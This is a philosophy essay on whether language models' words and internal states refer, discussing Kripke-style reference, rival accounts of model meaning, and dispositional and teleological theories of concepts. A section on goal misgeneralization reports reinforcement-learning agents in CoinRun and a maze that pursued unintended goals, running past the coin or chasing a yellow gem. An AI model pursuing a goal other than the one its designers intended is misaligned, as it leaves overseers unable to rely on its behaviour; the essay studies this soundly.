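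This explains how a practice could exist without universal deference, but not which causal relations make someone part of it. A parrot that learned "elm" from its owner is causally related to other speakers too. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that we shouldn't expect necessary and sufficient conditions, at least not ones that avoid words like "refer" and "mean". They cite Kripke, who also doubted that anyone could analyse reference in completely different terms.

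An account can reasonably do without strict conditions, since nobody can state them for being the same tree or the same table either. But it could still specify which relations count for more and in what circumstances a new practice begins. Otherwise it doesn't help with cases that were already unclear, such as Alfred's use of "Alpha" for any noise or the early use of "Madagascar" for the island. And if it can't be stated without the word "refer", it describes how reference spreads but doesn't explain how anything came to refer.

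Cappelen and Deutsch say that they aren't denying the importance of speakers' attitudes and intentions. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that shared content doesn't depend on deference in any way. Most of their cases remove deference from one or a few speakers and leave the rest of the community unchanged. A man who ignores how everyone else uses "arthritis" may still refer to arthritis with the word, but if everyone ignored everyone else's use from now on, they might soon have no common word. So a practice may need many people who adjust their use to one another's, even if it doesn't need any particular one of them. A disposition to adjust would be enough, and they wouldn't have to intend to preserve anything.

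## Whether language models inherit reference from their training text

If people can share a word's reference without deferring to anyone, perhaps a language model can share it too. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could not learn what words mean. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land until it can imitate their English perfectly, including what they say about coconuts. According to Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, they thought the octopus would not know what "coconut" means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. They thought language models were in the same position.

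Many language models now take images as input, so a user can show one a photograph of a coconut and ask what it is. Developers also let models act through tools, for example by running a search or operating software and then processing the results. This weakens the octopus argument for words like "coconut", but makes less difference to words like "Peano", or to "elm" as used by people who couldn't pick out an elm in a photograph.

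The octopus argument is also about what a system can learn, which is a different question from what its words refer to. The man who can't tell an elm from a beech hasn't learned to connect "elm" with elms, but his word still refers to them.

### The argument from "Peano"

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a system's words could refer even if it had only ever received text. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might be produced. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks in that shape. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it to someone, knowing of Peano only from a very short article that made this mistake. The ants' tracks aren't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano.

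Luke knows nothing that would single Peano out. He can't even infer that Peano went by that name when alive. Luke would still be talking about Peano even if everyone at the time had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and the two had got their present names only later.

Now suppose a developer trains a language model on the article Luke read, and the model prints the same sentence. A sceptic will say that the model has only had access to the shapes of words, and that shapes don't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote the training text, and that their use of "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano. This history gave Luke's word its reference although he knew nothing about it, so the model's ignorance shouldn't matter either. The reference of the model's word depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name for Peano.

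They don't claim to have settled this. A version of the paper quoted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye is more confident, saying that language models "obviously have the right kind of grounding to refer". The journal version says only that models seem much closer to Luke than to the ants, because they take part in conversations in ordinary ways. It also considers the objection that people who use "elm" must be able to draw some inferences from it, such as that an elm is a tree. But one would expect a language model to learn such connections between words.

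Intentions are a harder problem. Luke wants to speak the truth, so in one sense he intends to use "Peano" for whoever proved incompleteness. Gödel proved it, but Luke still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference doesn't depend on this sort of intention. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as the community does, and they leave open whether a language model could have one. Someone might argue that a model would need consciousness or goals of its own. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of models than of small children, who can refer to things without being able to explain what a language is.

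Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. It is natural to say that he has joined our community and is talking about Peano. This is a good answer to the octopus argument, because Izzy has had contact only with text. But it doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions, because Izzy presumably has intentions when he asks to get out.

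Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the argument to rely on a principle they call weak deference, on which a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the expression by interacting with a community that has used it with that meaning. This principle is too generous. It would apply to a parrot that learned "elm" from its owner, and to the man who heard of Napoleon and gave the name to his aardvark. Requiring the user to be a member of the community may exclude the parrot, but then we need to know what membership involves. If it requires a disposition to adjust one's use to other people's, language models have something like it, since they usually change how they use a word when someone corrects them. But the correction may not last, because most models' conversations are not added to their training data, as Koch notes.

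### A design in place of an intention

Koch tries to show that language models can inherit reference without intentions. He assumes for the sake of argument that they have no mental states at all. Kripke required someone who learns a name to intend to use it as the person he got it from does. Koch accepts this for human learners, though he thinks that afterwards they only have to refrain from deciding to use the name differently. He takes the purpose of Kripke's requirement to be ensuring that the learner continues an existing practice, unlike someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He concludes that anything else that ensured this would work just as well.

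Koch argues that a language model's design ensures that it follows human usage. The first stage of training matters most for reference. As the model learns to predict text, it comes to use names as the writers of the text used them, and it can't decide to do otherwise. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, so that it doesn't respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Koch admits that this conformity to human usage is only a fact about present models, and that someone could train a system to depart from it.

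He extends the argument to kind terms, including "elm tree". Whoever introduced a word like this may have needed a special intention, such as the intention to use it for everything of the same kind as certain trees. But a model that gets the word from its training text isn't introducing it. The same goes for "money" and "point guard", if these words also apply to anything of the same type as certain examples.

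The claim that a model can't depart from what names refer to in its training text is too strong. Suppose a user writes that she has named her aardvark Napoleon, and asks what to feed him. If the model answers "Napoleon will enjoy termites", "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, although nearly every "Napoleon" in its training text referred to the Emperor. Koch allows that a chatbot could take over a name's reference from a user's message. If so, the model's design ensures only that it continues *some* practice of using the name, and something else has to determine which one. This is less of a problem for "elm", which has one common use.

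His argument also has a consequence that some people won't like. If a hypnotist trains Ben to say "elm" whenever he sees certain leaves, in order to make him match other people's use of the word, then that training ensures continuity too. Ben's "elm" would therefore refer to elms even if he never had a thought about them. That seems acceptable if the claim is only about the English word Ben utters, not about anything he means by it.

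### Using words as words

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green agrees that models' words refer, but thinks there is an easier way to show it. Green doubts Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models represent words as lists of numbers that depend on how often words occur together, and only a well-confirmed psychological theory could show that people do the same. People also use words to describe a red beach ball in front of them, to apologise and to warn, and models may be unable to do these things.

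His alternative comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used the term *phatic act* for uttering words as words of a certain language and grammar, whether or not the speaker understands them. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks, and he could say something true without knowing what he was saying. If dust happened to settle in the same shape, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Since there is strong evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar, he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings, including words like "every" and "might" as well as names and kind terms.

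Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was comparing what people and models do with words, not how they do it. A person who can't see a beach ball, or can't apologise, can still use a name to refer. This seems right, since Kripke's and Putnam's examples already showed that a speaker needs very few abilities to refer. But Koch needn't grant that current models have no perceptual capacities, because many of them can describe a beach ball in a photograph.

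He also makes two objections to the appeal to phatic acts. One is that such acts require an intention. An English speaker whose cough sounds exactly like "go" hasn't uttered the word. In an example from John Searle, Italian troops capture an American soldier, who tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German poetry he doesn't understand. Koch holds that the recitation is a phatic act only if the soldier intends to produce a German sentence. If models have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts.

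The other objection is that grammar can't connect a name with a particular thing. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it in a grammatical sentence, and somebody he has never heard of happens to have that name. He clearly isn't referring to that person.

The cough is weaker evidence that a phatic act requires an intention than it seems. A cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go" because the English word had nothing to do with why the speaker made the sound. But when a model prints "go", people's use of the word is a large part of why. Green could therefore say that a phatic act requires this sort of explanation rather than an intention. This would also exclude "Buguhajorishka", because nobody's use of that name explains why Koch produced it. But on this account, the word's history connects it with what it stands for and grammar contributes very little, which is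 close to the view that Green wanted to replace.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, also thinks that language models' outputs can be true or false, but he denies that a chain of communication runs through their training. He contrasts language models with his bank's computer. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When the bank sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. A chain leads from the form he or his son filled in, through a system the bank set up for this purpose, to the email.

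He finds no such chain in a language model, because training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone counting how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy would get the same total whatever Kant meant by his sentences.

The comparison isn't very close. Training produces a system that uses "and" much as the writers did, while counting a word produces nothing that uses it. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's description of how it works. He knows that the model can't observe its own processing, and according to its reply to him, the description drew on published accounts of language models. Those accounts may be accurate about training, but they don't settle the philosophical question of whether learning statistics about words breaks a chain of communication.

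Wheeler thinks reference comes instead from the intentions of the people who designed the model. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth, although it intends nothing, because its designers made it to do so. Language models likewise have the function of giving true and relevant answers. If an exact duplicate of a model arose by accident, without any training on human writing, its outputs would be neither true nor false.

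A model's designers have never heard of most of the people and things its output mentions, so their intention would have to be general, such as that the model produce true English sentences. But an English sentence about elms can be true only if "elm" already refers to something. The designers' intention may therefore explain why the output counts as English, but the history of the word has to explain why "elm" refers to elms.

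The designers' intention also seems unlikely to make much difference. Two companies could train identical models on identical text, one to answer questions and the other only to compress files, which a good predictor of text can help with. If somebody later got the second model to print "Elms are trees", it would be strange for the sentence to mean nothing when the same sentence from the first model was true. The design argument can avoid this result if it is based on how a model works and not on why anyone built it. Wheeler's account can't, because it makes reference depend on what the designers wanted, and so still relies on intentions, though not the model's.

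### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2024 that language models are like photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce copies whose words have meaning. As Mandelkern and Linzen report their view, models don't belong to our linguistic community, but their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible. An expression is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with that language's conventions.

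Hattiangadi and Schoubye also connect derived meaning with Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). On her earlier account of names, a name refers to a thing because the speaker's thinking of that thing produced the utterance. Derived meaning would be compatible with this account if the relevant thoughts could be those of the people who wrote the training text.

Names that nobody has used before are a difficulty for this view. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. Suppose a botanist gives a model her notes on an unknown kind of elm and asks for a name. The model prints "glassbark elm" and keeps using it for trees of that kind. "Glassbark" has no history of use for the model to preserve.

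Perhaps the model can borrow the reference of other words. Koch thinks it plausible that a language model could introduce a name with a description, and that users could then adopt the name. The words in the description would have a history even if the name didn't. But a description fixes the reference of a new name because somebody uses it to introduce the name, as Leverrier does with "Neptune" in Kripke's example, and it isn't clear that a model could do this without an intention. The botanist might supply the intention by accepting the suggestion. If two models settled on the name while exchanging messages and no person ever saw it, no person could supply the intention, so either the name would refer to nothing or something about the models would have to give it a reference.

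Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that copies have meaning, but only if the original was meaningful and the process preserves what it meant. A photograph of the ants' tracks has no more meaning than the tracks do. If someone copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand and made enough bad mistakes, the result would no longer have the meaning of her book. They also present Lederman and Mahowald with a dilemma:

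- If someone can understand an output without interpreting it as its producer did, then intelligibility is too easy to achieve. People could understand any marks at all in line with the conventions of some possible language.
- If understanding an output requires interpreting it as its producer did, then nobody can understand the output of a language model, because the model had no interpretation.

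In the first case, the output has only what they call *ersatz meaning*, which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. On their account, this explains why the output of language models seems meaningful and can even teach people things.

The first half of the dilemma leaves out how the output came about. Unlike the ants, a model prints English sentences because people wrote English. So although people could interpret any marks as a sentence of some possible language, someone who reads the model's output as English isn't choosing a language arbitrarily.

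Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English\*, that has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different word meanings. A model trained on English\* would have the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility.

But the same argument would apply to photocopiers. A photocopier would produce the same marks from a page of English\* as from an identical-looking page of English, yet one copy would be in English\* and the other in English. Each copy keeps its meaning even though the machine is insensitive to the difference. The statistics also seem unlikely to stay the same. If people switched the meanings of "elm" and "beech", they would soon be writing about "Dutch beech disease", because what they write about trees depends partly on what happens to trees.

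This answers the objection from English\*, but not the objection that language models don't really copy, because they rearrange words into sentences that nobody has written before. That may not matter for reference. If a cat knocked magnetic words around on a fridge until they read "tall elm", the magnet marked "elm" would still have an English word on it, although nobody had said anything. A model's sentences are much less accidental than the cat's. The analogy with copying therefore explains what the individual words stand for more convincingly than it explains what, if anything, the model has asserted.

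### The dominant source

Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), start from a different theory of names, Gareth Evans's, on which a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. This helps explain why "Madagascar" refers to the island and not the mainland, because most of what people believed about the place they called "Madagascar" centuries after Marco Polo came from the island. Evans was thinking of people's beliefs, but Cappelen and Dever think philosophers should remove what is peculiar to humans from such theories before applying them to machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote their principle that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

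Koch makes a similar proposal. A model contains data about which words tend to occur near a name, and this data comes from people who had beliefs about the person with that name. The name as the model uses it could then refer to the dominant source of those people's beliefs, even if the model has no beliefs of its own.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the data about all of them is associated with the name, there may be no dominant source. If there is one, it may be a famous boxer, and then a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, because the principle mentions only training. A natural repair would be to include the conversation, where the information about credit scores comes from the customer's records. But we would then need to specify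 how much weight a few lines of conversation have relative to an enormous body of training text.

Kind terms raise the qua problem again. Most of what people have written about elms goes back, directly or through other writers, to particular trees. Each was an elm, but also a tree and a plant. Tracing the information to these trees doesn't explain why "elm" applies to all elms and not to all trees.

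Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that not every effect represents its cause. A muddy floor may have a dominant causal source without representing it. This is a serious problem if the principle is meant to explain how states inside a model come to represent things, but less serious if the principle concerns only English words, which already represent things when people use them.

### Do language models lack the right states?

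Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe that words have no literal meaning without the user's intentions. They therefore need a second premise, that language models don't have even implicit intentions of the right kind. In their account, someone implicitly intends to talk about the mammal if she says "bat" because of a thought that contains her concept of the mammal. They give several reasons to deny that anything similar happens in a language model.

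Before a language model processes text, a program divides it into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each type of token a number. One common method starts with characters and repeatedly merges strings that often occur together. For English, it is likely to create a token for "ee" or "ea", but not for "aa". Because strings like "ee" and "ea" are frequent but not meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the process loses information about which units have a meaning.

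But the tokens, taken in order, still spell out the text, so a system could learn from them which sequences form words. Readers do something similar, since most letters don't mean anything by themselves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the same type of network can process proteins, images or brain scans, and cannot detect which of these its numbers stand for. This is plausible for an untrained network. Whether it is true of a network trained on English depends on what the training has produced, which we can't learn from the general design.

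A model converts each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, "bat" has the same vector whether it is used for the mammal or the piece of sports equipment. A state involving this vector could cause the model to print "bat" without determining which of the two the word stands for. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal that can, Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer.

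Their claim about vectors is true only at the start of the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which many layers change each vector in turn. At each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" takes in information from "mammals" and "fly" in an answer to a question about flying mammals, and from different words in a report of a cricket match. So the deeper layers generally represent the same word differently in different contexts, which helps the model predict "wings" in the answer and "ball" in the cricket report.

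When Wheeler asked ChatGPT about the name "Tom Jones", it distinguished a singer, a playwright and the hero of a novel. It matched questions about Las Vegas with the singer, questions about *The Fantasticks* with the playwright, and questions about literary themes with the hero. ChatGPT's explanation of how it ranks the candidates is poor evidence of how it works, but its matches depend on context.

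Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger case when there is no context. If a model begins a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing before "bat" favours either meaning, and in most current models the vector for a word can't reflect the words after it. Sita, by contrast, has one kind of bat in mind before she speaks. Green discusses a similar case where the training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate. He thinks that context will often settle which one the model's word stands for, and that sometimes there will be no fact of the matter. That seems right for "bat" too, but it doesn't follow that "window" is meaningless in the same sentence.

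None of this shows that the vectors stand for mammals or sports equipment. Two internal states could keep two patterns of use apart without representing anything outside the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that a set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, but so do the patterns of activity in Sita's brain. Something has to single out the right interpretation in her case, and we would have to know what it is before denying that a model could have it.

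Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens. If a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens occur together, and if it has any implicit intentions, they are to predict the missing token. They recognise that human feedback may play a part in later training, but describe it as another way of deciding which completion is correct.

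This describes the first stage of training well, but it is a poor description of what now follows. Developers often let a model write a whole answer, then reward it based on whether people prefer the answer, the program runs, or the solution is right. There is no missing token for the model to predict in these cases, or when somebody uses the finished model.

What a system is trained to do doesn't settle what it represents. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, but people have beliefs about trees as well as about having children. Mandelkern and Linzen think it plausible that models learn to represent what writers are trying to communicate, because this helps them predict what the writers will write next. A general description of a model's training can't show whether that particular model does this.

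At each step a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program that runs it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and values of around 0.7 or 0.8 are said to work best. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this with how Sita tells someone to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She could word the directions differently, but any sentence she might choose would express what she believes about the subway. A model, however, may give incompatible answers to the same question on different occasions.

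The randomness can't be essential to their argument, because an engineer can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, and that would hardly give meaning to words that had none. The incompatible answers are better evidence. If a model recommends the F train on one occasion and a train that goes to the Bronx on another, it is hard to attribute both answers to a settled belief about the route. But this is a reason to doubt that the model believes what it prints, not that its words refer, since the second answer is wrong only if its words stand for a particular train and place.

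None of these reasons is decisive, so the second premise remains unproven. Perhaps the best argument for it is that nobody has shown what would make any state inside a model be about elms, mammals or trains. That does not settle the question, and the premise may be true of some models and false of others.

### The words and the concepts

Most of these arguments concern the words a model prints. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. So does Koch, although he has some sympathy for the view that a model always refers to whatever its words stand for. Green takes no position on whether machines understand language, and Wheeler considers such understanding irrelevant to whether what machines print is true. If any of them is right, "elm" in a model's output can refer to elms, but it doesn't follow that the model has a concept of elms.

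Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is about a model's internal states, and only their first premise connects those states to their conclusion about its words. Their arguments for the first premise are much stronger for ambiguous words like "bat" than for words with a single established meaning, like "elm". So even if models have no concepts, "elm" could still refer to elms when they print it, because people have used the word to refer to elms.

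Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by denying that meaning consists in a relation to things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, hold that language models can capture part of the meaning of words because they capture how concepts relate to each other. This approach works best for a word like "and", which may get its meaning from the pattern of acceptance that Horwich describes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, without meaning anything. A simpler objection applies to "elm". Putnam's concepts of an elm and a beech were related to his other concepts in the same ways, so relations among concepts didn't make his word "elm" stand for elms rather than beeches.

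The reference of a model's words could also differ from the reference of its internal states. For example, a model might label photographs of both elms and beeches "elm". The label is false when the photograph shows a beech, because the English word refers to elms. But the internal state that produces the label responds to both kinds of tree, and the history of the English word doesn't settle whether that state misrepresents the beech as an elm or correctly represents it as either an elm or a beech.

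## Whether an AI system's own dispositions fix what its concepts refer to

A model that labels photographs of both elms and beeches as "elm" has an internal state that responds to both kinds of tree. We can look at the model's own dispositions to find out what that state refers to, as a dispositional account does for people. Here, a network has a concept if it has an internal state that responds to a certain class of inputs and guides what the network does next. Some philosophers would also require that the concept combine freely with others in deliberation, but *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* allows that even human concepts might lack this feature.

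A state could respond to snow without affecting the network's output, so researchers need to check that it does affect it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a vector describing a pattern in the network's activity. For strategic themes that people had already labelled, they found that adding a little of a theme's vector to the network's activity could improve its choice of moves in puzzles on that theme.

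### Wolves in snow

Suppose developers train a network on 1,000 photographs to tell wolves from dogs. All 500 wolves are standing in snow, and all 500 dogs are standing on grass. By the end of training the network labels every photograph correctly, and whenever a certain internal state, W, is active, it prints "wolf". The developers then try it on 400 new photographs, half of which have the backgrounds swapped. With invented numbers, the results might be:

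| Photographs | Times W is active | Mistakes if W refers to wolves | Mistakes if W refers to snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wolves in snow | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 dogs on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 dogs in snow | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 wolves on grass | 0 | 100 | 0 |

W is wrong about half of the photographs if it refers to wolves, but never wrong if it refers to snow. The printed labels are wrong about the same 200 photographs either way, because the English words "wolf" and "dog" refer to wolves and dogs. But the network's dispositions fit both interpretations of W. This is the problem of error again, and the simplest dispositional account implies that W refers to snow.

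A rule that a state refers to whatever involves the fewest mistakes would make mistakes impossible, because W always perfectly fits the class of whatever activates it. Suppose W had also failed to respond to three photographs of snow in deep shadow. "Snow" would then involve three mistakes and "brightly lit snow" would involve none. Lewis's preference for natural classes would exclude a class as odd as "whatever activates W", but it doesn't help us choose between wolves and snow, which are both natural enough.

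### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found real cases like this in video games. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

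Counting coins can be a misleading way to tell whether an agent is pursuing them, because an agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to solve the problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent could have gained the small difference just by avoiding monsters and lava, so its score does not show that it was even partly pursuing coins.

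It also isn't obvious whether the agent had instead learned to move right or to head for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So it seems to have learned to move right. But the agent had two trained parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were typically highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. If dispositions fix reference, the two parts had different concepts of the goal, and neither was a concept of the coin.

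In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in the maze, and the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal *if* it is meant to collect lines and not gems. Its training had never separated the colour from the shape, so it seems that only what the designers wanted could make the gem the wrong choice.

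These agents were tiny by today's standards, but the difficulty doesn't depend on size. More varied training data separates more features, but some will still always occur together.

### Better conditions and more information

Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't help with the wolf classifier. W responds to a husky in snow even when the photograph is sharp and well lit. One could exclude photographs of dogs in snow as misleading, but calling them misleading assumes that W refers to wolves.

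A more promising question is what the network would respond to after more varied training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

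However, what a network learns from more varied data depends on which data the developers add. If they add images of wolves on grass labelled "wolf", W will probably come to respond to wolves. If they add images of dogs in snow and label those "wolf" too, W will go on responding to snow. Both additions make the data more varied. We must already take W to refer to wolves to say that the first would teach the network what W refers to and the second would mislead it.

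The way people would revise their classifications after learning more can help fix what their concepts refer to, because people can regard their earlier classifications as mistakes. The classifier can't do this. Its weights stay fixed after training, and if the developers retrain it, nothing in the new version marks the old labels as errors. The network's own dispositions therefore don't determine whether retraining corrected W or gave it a new reference.

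An agent in *CoinRun* comes closer to revising its own concept. It first trained on levels with the coin at the right, then kept learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any reward information there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, though nobody had told it that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't.

If the agent's own way of learning would lead it from either goal to the coin once the two goals required different actions, that is a fact about the agent, even if, as one might object, its designers wanted it to pursue coins and built its learning method to solve exactly this problem. Their aims only explain why it has the disposition. People's ways of learning also have causes that they didn't choose. A more serious problem is that the standard agent had no such disposition, so this repair can't explain why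 that agent was wrong to run past the coin.

### What training selected for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to find a standard of correctness in a network's history. They start from theories on which a state's function depends on what past success selected it for, and they treat training as the equivalent of natural selection. On this view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training kept the state because it carried that information.

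During training, W carried information about both wolves and snow, since they always occurred together. Training kept W because its responses to snow matched the "wolf" labels, which people had assigned because they saw wolves in the photographs. One could therefore say that training selected W for detecting snow, or for detecting wolves by means of snow. The same difficulty arises for the frog's tongue, which could be for catching flies or for catching small dark things.

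If W refers to whatever caused the labels, it refers to wolves, and the network is mistaken about the husky. This doesn't require anyone to have had an intention about W. If the company had hired a lazy worker who typed "wolf" whenever a photograph was mostly white, snow would have caused the labels, and W would refer to snow even though the company wanted a wolf detector. But a careful worker has to recognise wolves, and presumably thinks of them as wolves. So W's reference depends on a person who already has a concept of wolves, even though it doesn't come from the designers' intentions. On Dretske's account, a child's word depends on the parents in the same way when they correct the child.

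The coin is a better case for this approach, because nobody has to label anything. The game gives a reward when the agent touches the coin, and would do so even if the programmer had meant to reward something else. Training therefore selected the agent for reaching coins, and the agent fails at this when it runs past one. But the approach doesn't settle the case of the yellow line, because everything that earned a reward in that maze was both yellow and a line. One could appeal to what the designers wanted, or accept that it was indeterminate whether the agent's state referred to lines or to yellow things. Indeterminacy seems the better answer, since the designers' preference made no difference to how the agent learned or what it did.

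On Millikan's account, what a sign refers to depends on how others respond to it. If a farmer locks up his sheep whenever the network prints "wolf", this is useful only when a wolf is nearby, which suggests that W refers to wolves. But a ski resort could use the same network to decide whether there was enough snow to open. If these uses became established, W would refer to wolves on the farm and to snow at the resort, even though the two copies of the network were identical. This is consistent, but it means that users' purposes largely replace designers' intentions in determining what W refers to.

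### Training for the truth

Language models raise a further problem because the first stage of training only requires them to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from a model's *ultimate* functions, which are what it has to achieve by predicting text. They find a suitable function in training from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question by standards that usually include truthfulness, a second system learns to predict their rankings, and developers then adjust the model to produce answers the second system rates highly. If this training favours true answers, a model that later prints a falsehood has failed at one of its functions. A model can have this function even if it often fails at it. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, an animal may frequently react as if there were a predator when there isn't, because a false alarm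 harms it much less than failing to detect a real predator.

A difficulty with this argument is that raters reward answers they believe to be true. If no rater can tell an elm from a beech, a model that confuses the two trees will get as much reward as one that doesn't. Training would then select for states that match what the raters believe about "elms", and it would be unclear whether those states had the function of carrying information about elms. This is less of a problem where developers can check the answer without relying on opinion, for example by running a program to see if it works.

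It is not a very strong objection that the first stage of training produces most of a model's abilities, while the comparatively short second stage is supposed to make the difference between states that refer and states that don't. How much a model can do is a separate matter from what its states refer to. A state could make a model much better at predicting text without having the function of tracking anything outside the text. The objection also has a partial answer on its own terms. Raw language models were already writing sensible text before developers trained them on feedback, but in a 2026 post about the finished version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the later stage has become more and more central to what models can do.

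Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that track which pieces are where, because this helps to predict the next legal move. Work on such models indicates that these states affect their output. Nobody rated the model's answers or told it there was a board. This is good evidence that training can select for states that track the situation a text describes. But Othello is a special case, because the list of moves determines the position of every piece, whereas no amount of text about elms implies where each elm is. The Othello states could also stand for a complicated property of the list of moves, though this may not really differ from the state of the game.

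Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, objects that engineers also adjust a simple controller, such as one that might keep an oven at a set temperature, until its internal states guide it successfully. In both cases, he says, a human judges the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states refer to temperature in a very modest way. They don't claim that a system with such states understands anything. Kryszak's second point is harder for them to answer if human judgement makes something a success. But an oven at 300 degrees burns the bread whether or not anyone is there to judge it, and some of the tasks developers train models to do also have results that don't depend on human judgement.

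Recent robots provide clearer examples. In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, a model trained on images and language together with records of a robot's posture and movements. Training keeps some of the model's states because they help it choose actions that have the right effect on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a camera alone would be enough, because a model that takes in images still needs the right history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Without that history, W might refer to patches of white in the image rather than to wolves or snow. A camera and a robotic arm would therefore not solve the distality problem by themselves.

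### Base model, trained model or conversation

So far it has been possible to speak of "the network's dispositions" as though there were only one set of them. With a language model, there are at least three candidates:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text;
- the model after further training to answer questions and carry out tasks;
- the model in one conversation, under one particular prompt.

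The base model is the hardest to fit into a dispositional account. To predict well, it has to call elms "elms" and beeches "beeches" after text written by a botanist, but mix them up after text written by someone who does. It is therefore disposed to apply "elm" to a beech after some texts but not after others, and neither is a mistake in prediction. One could count only what it does after texts by people who know their trees, but that would mean choosing the ideal conditions with the answer in mind.

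Further training makes one way of answering much more common than the rest. If a developer rewards the model for identifying trees correctly, calling a beech an elm counts as a failure, even where it would have been a good prediction. This makes it easier to say that the model has a disposition to apply "elm" to elms, and to say what it was selected for. But the model still has the base model's ability to imitate other writers, which a user can often bring out by asking for a story about a gardener who confuses the two trees.

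A prompt can also give the model a new task. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, received the names of some colours, such as red and cyan, with the numerical codes computers use for them. It then did well at supplying the codes for colours not among these examples. Each colour has a correct code, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a few examples in a prompt can give a model a function that concerns the world. They accept that the function disappears when the conversation ends. People acquire most of their concepts quite differently.

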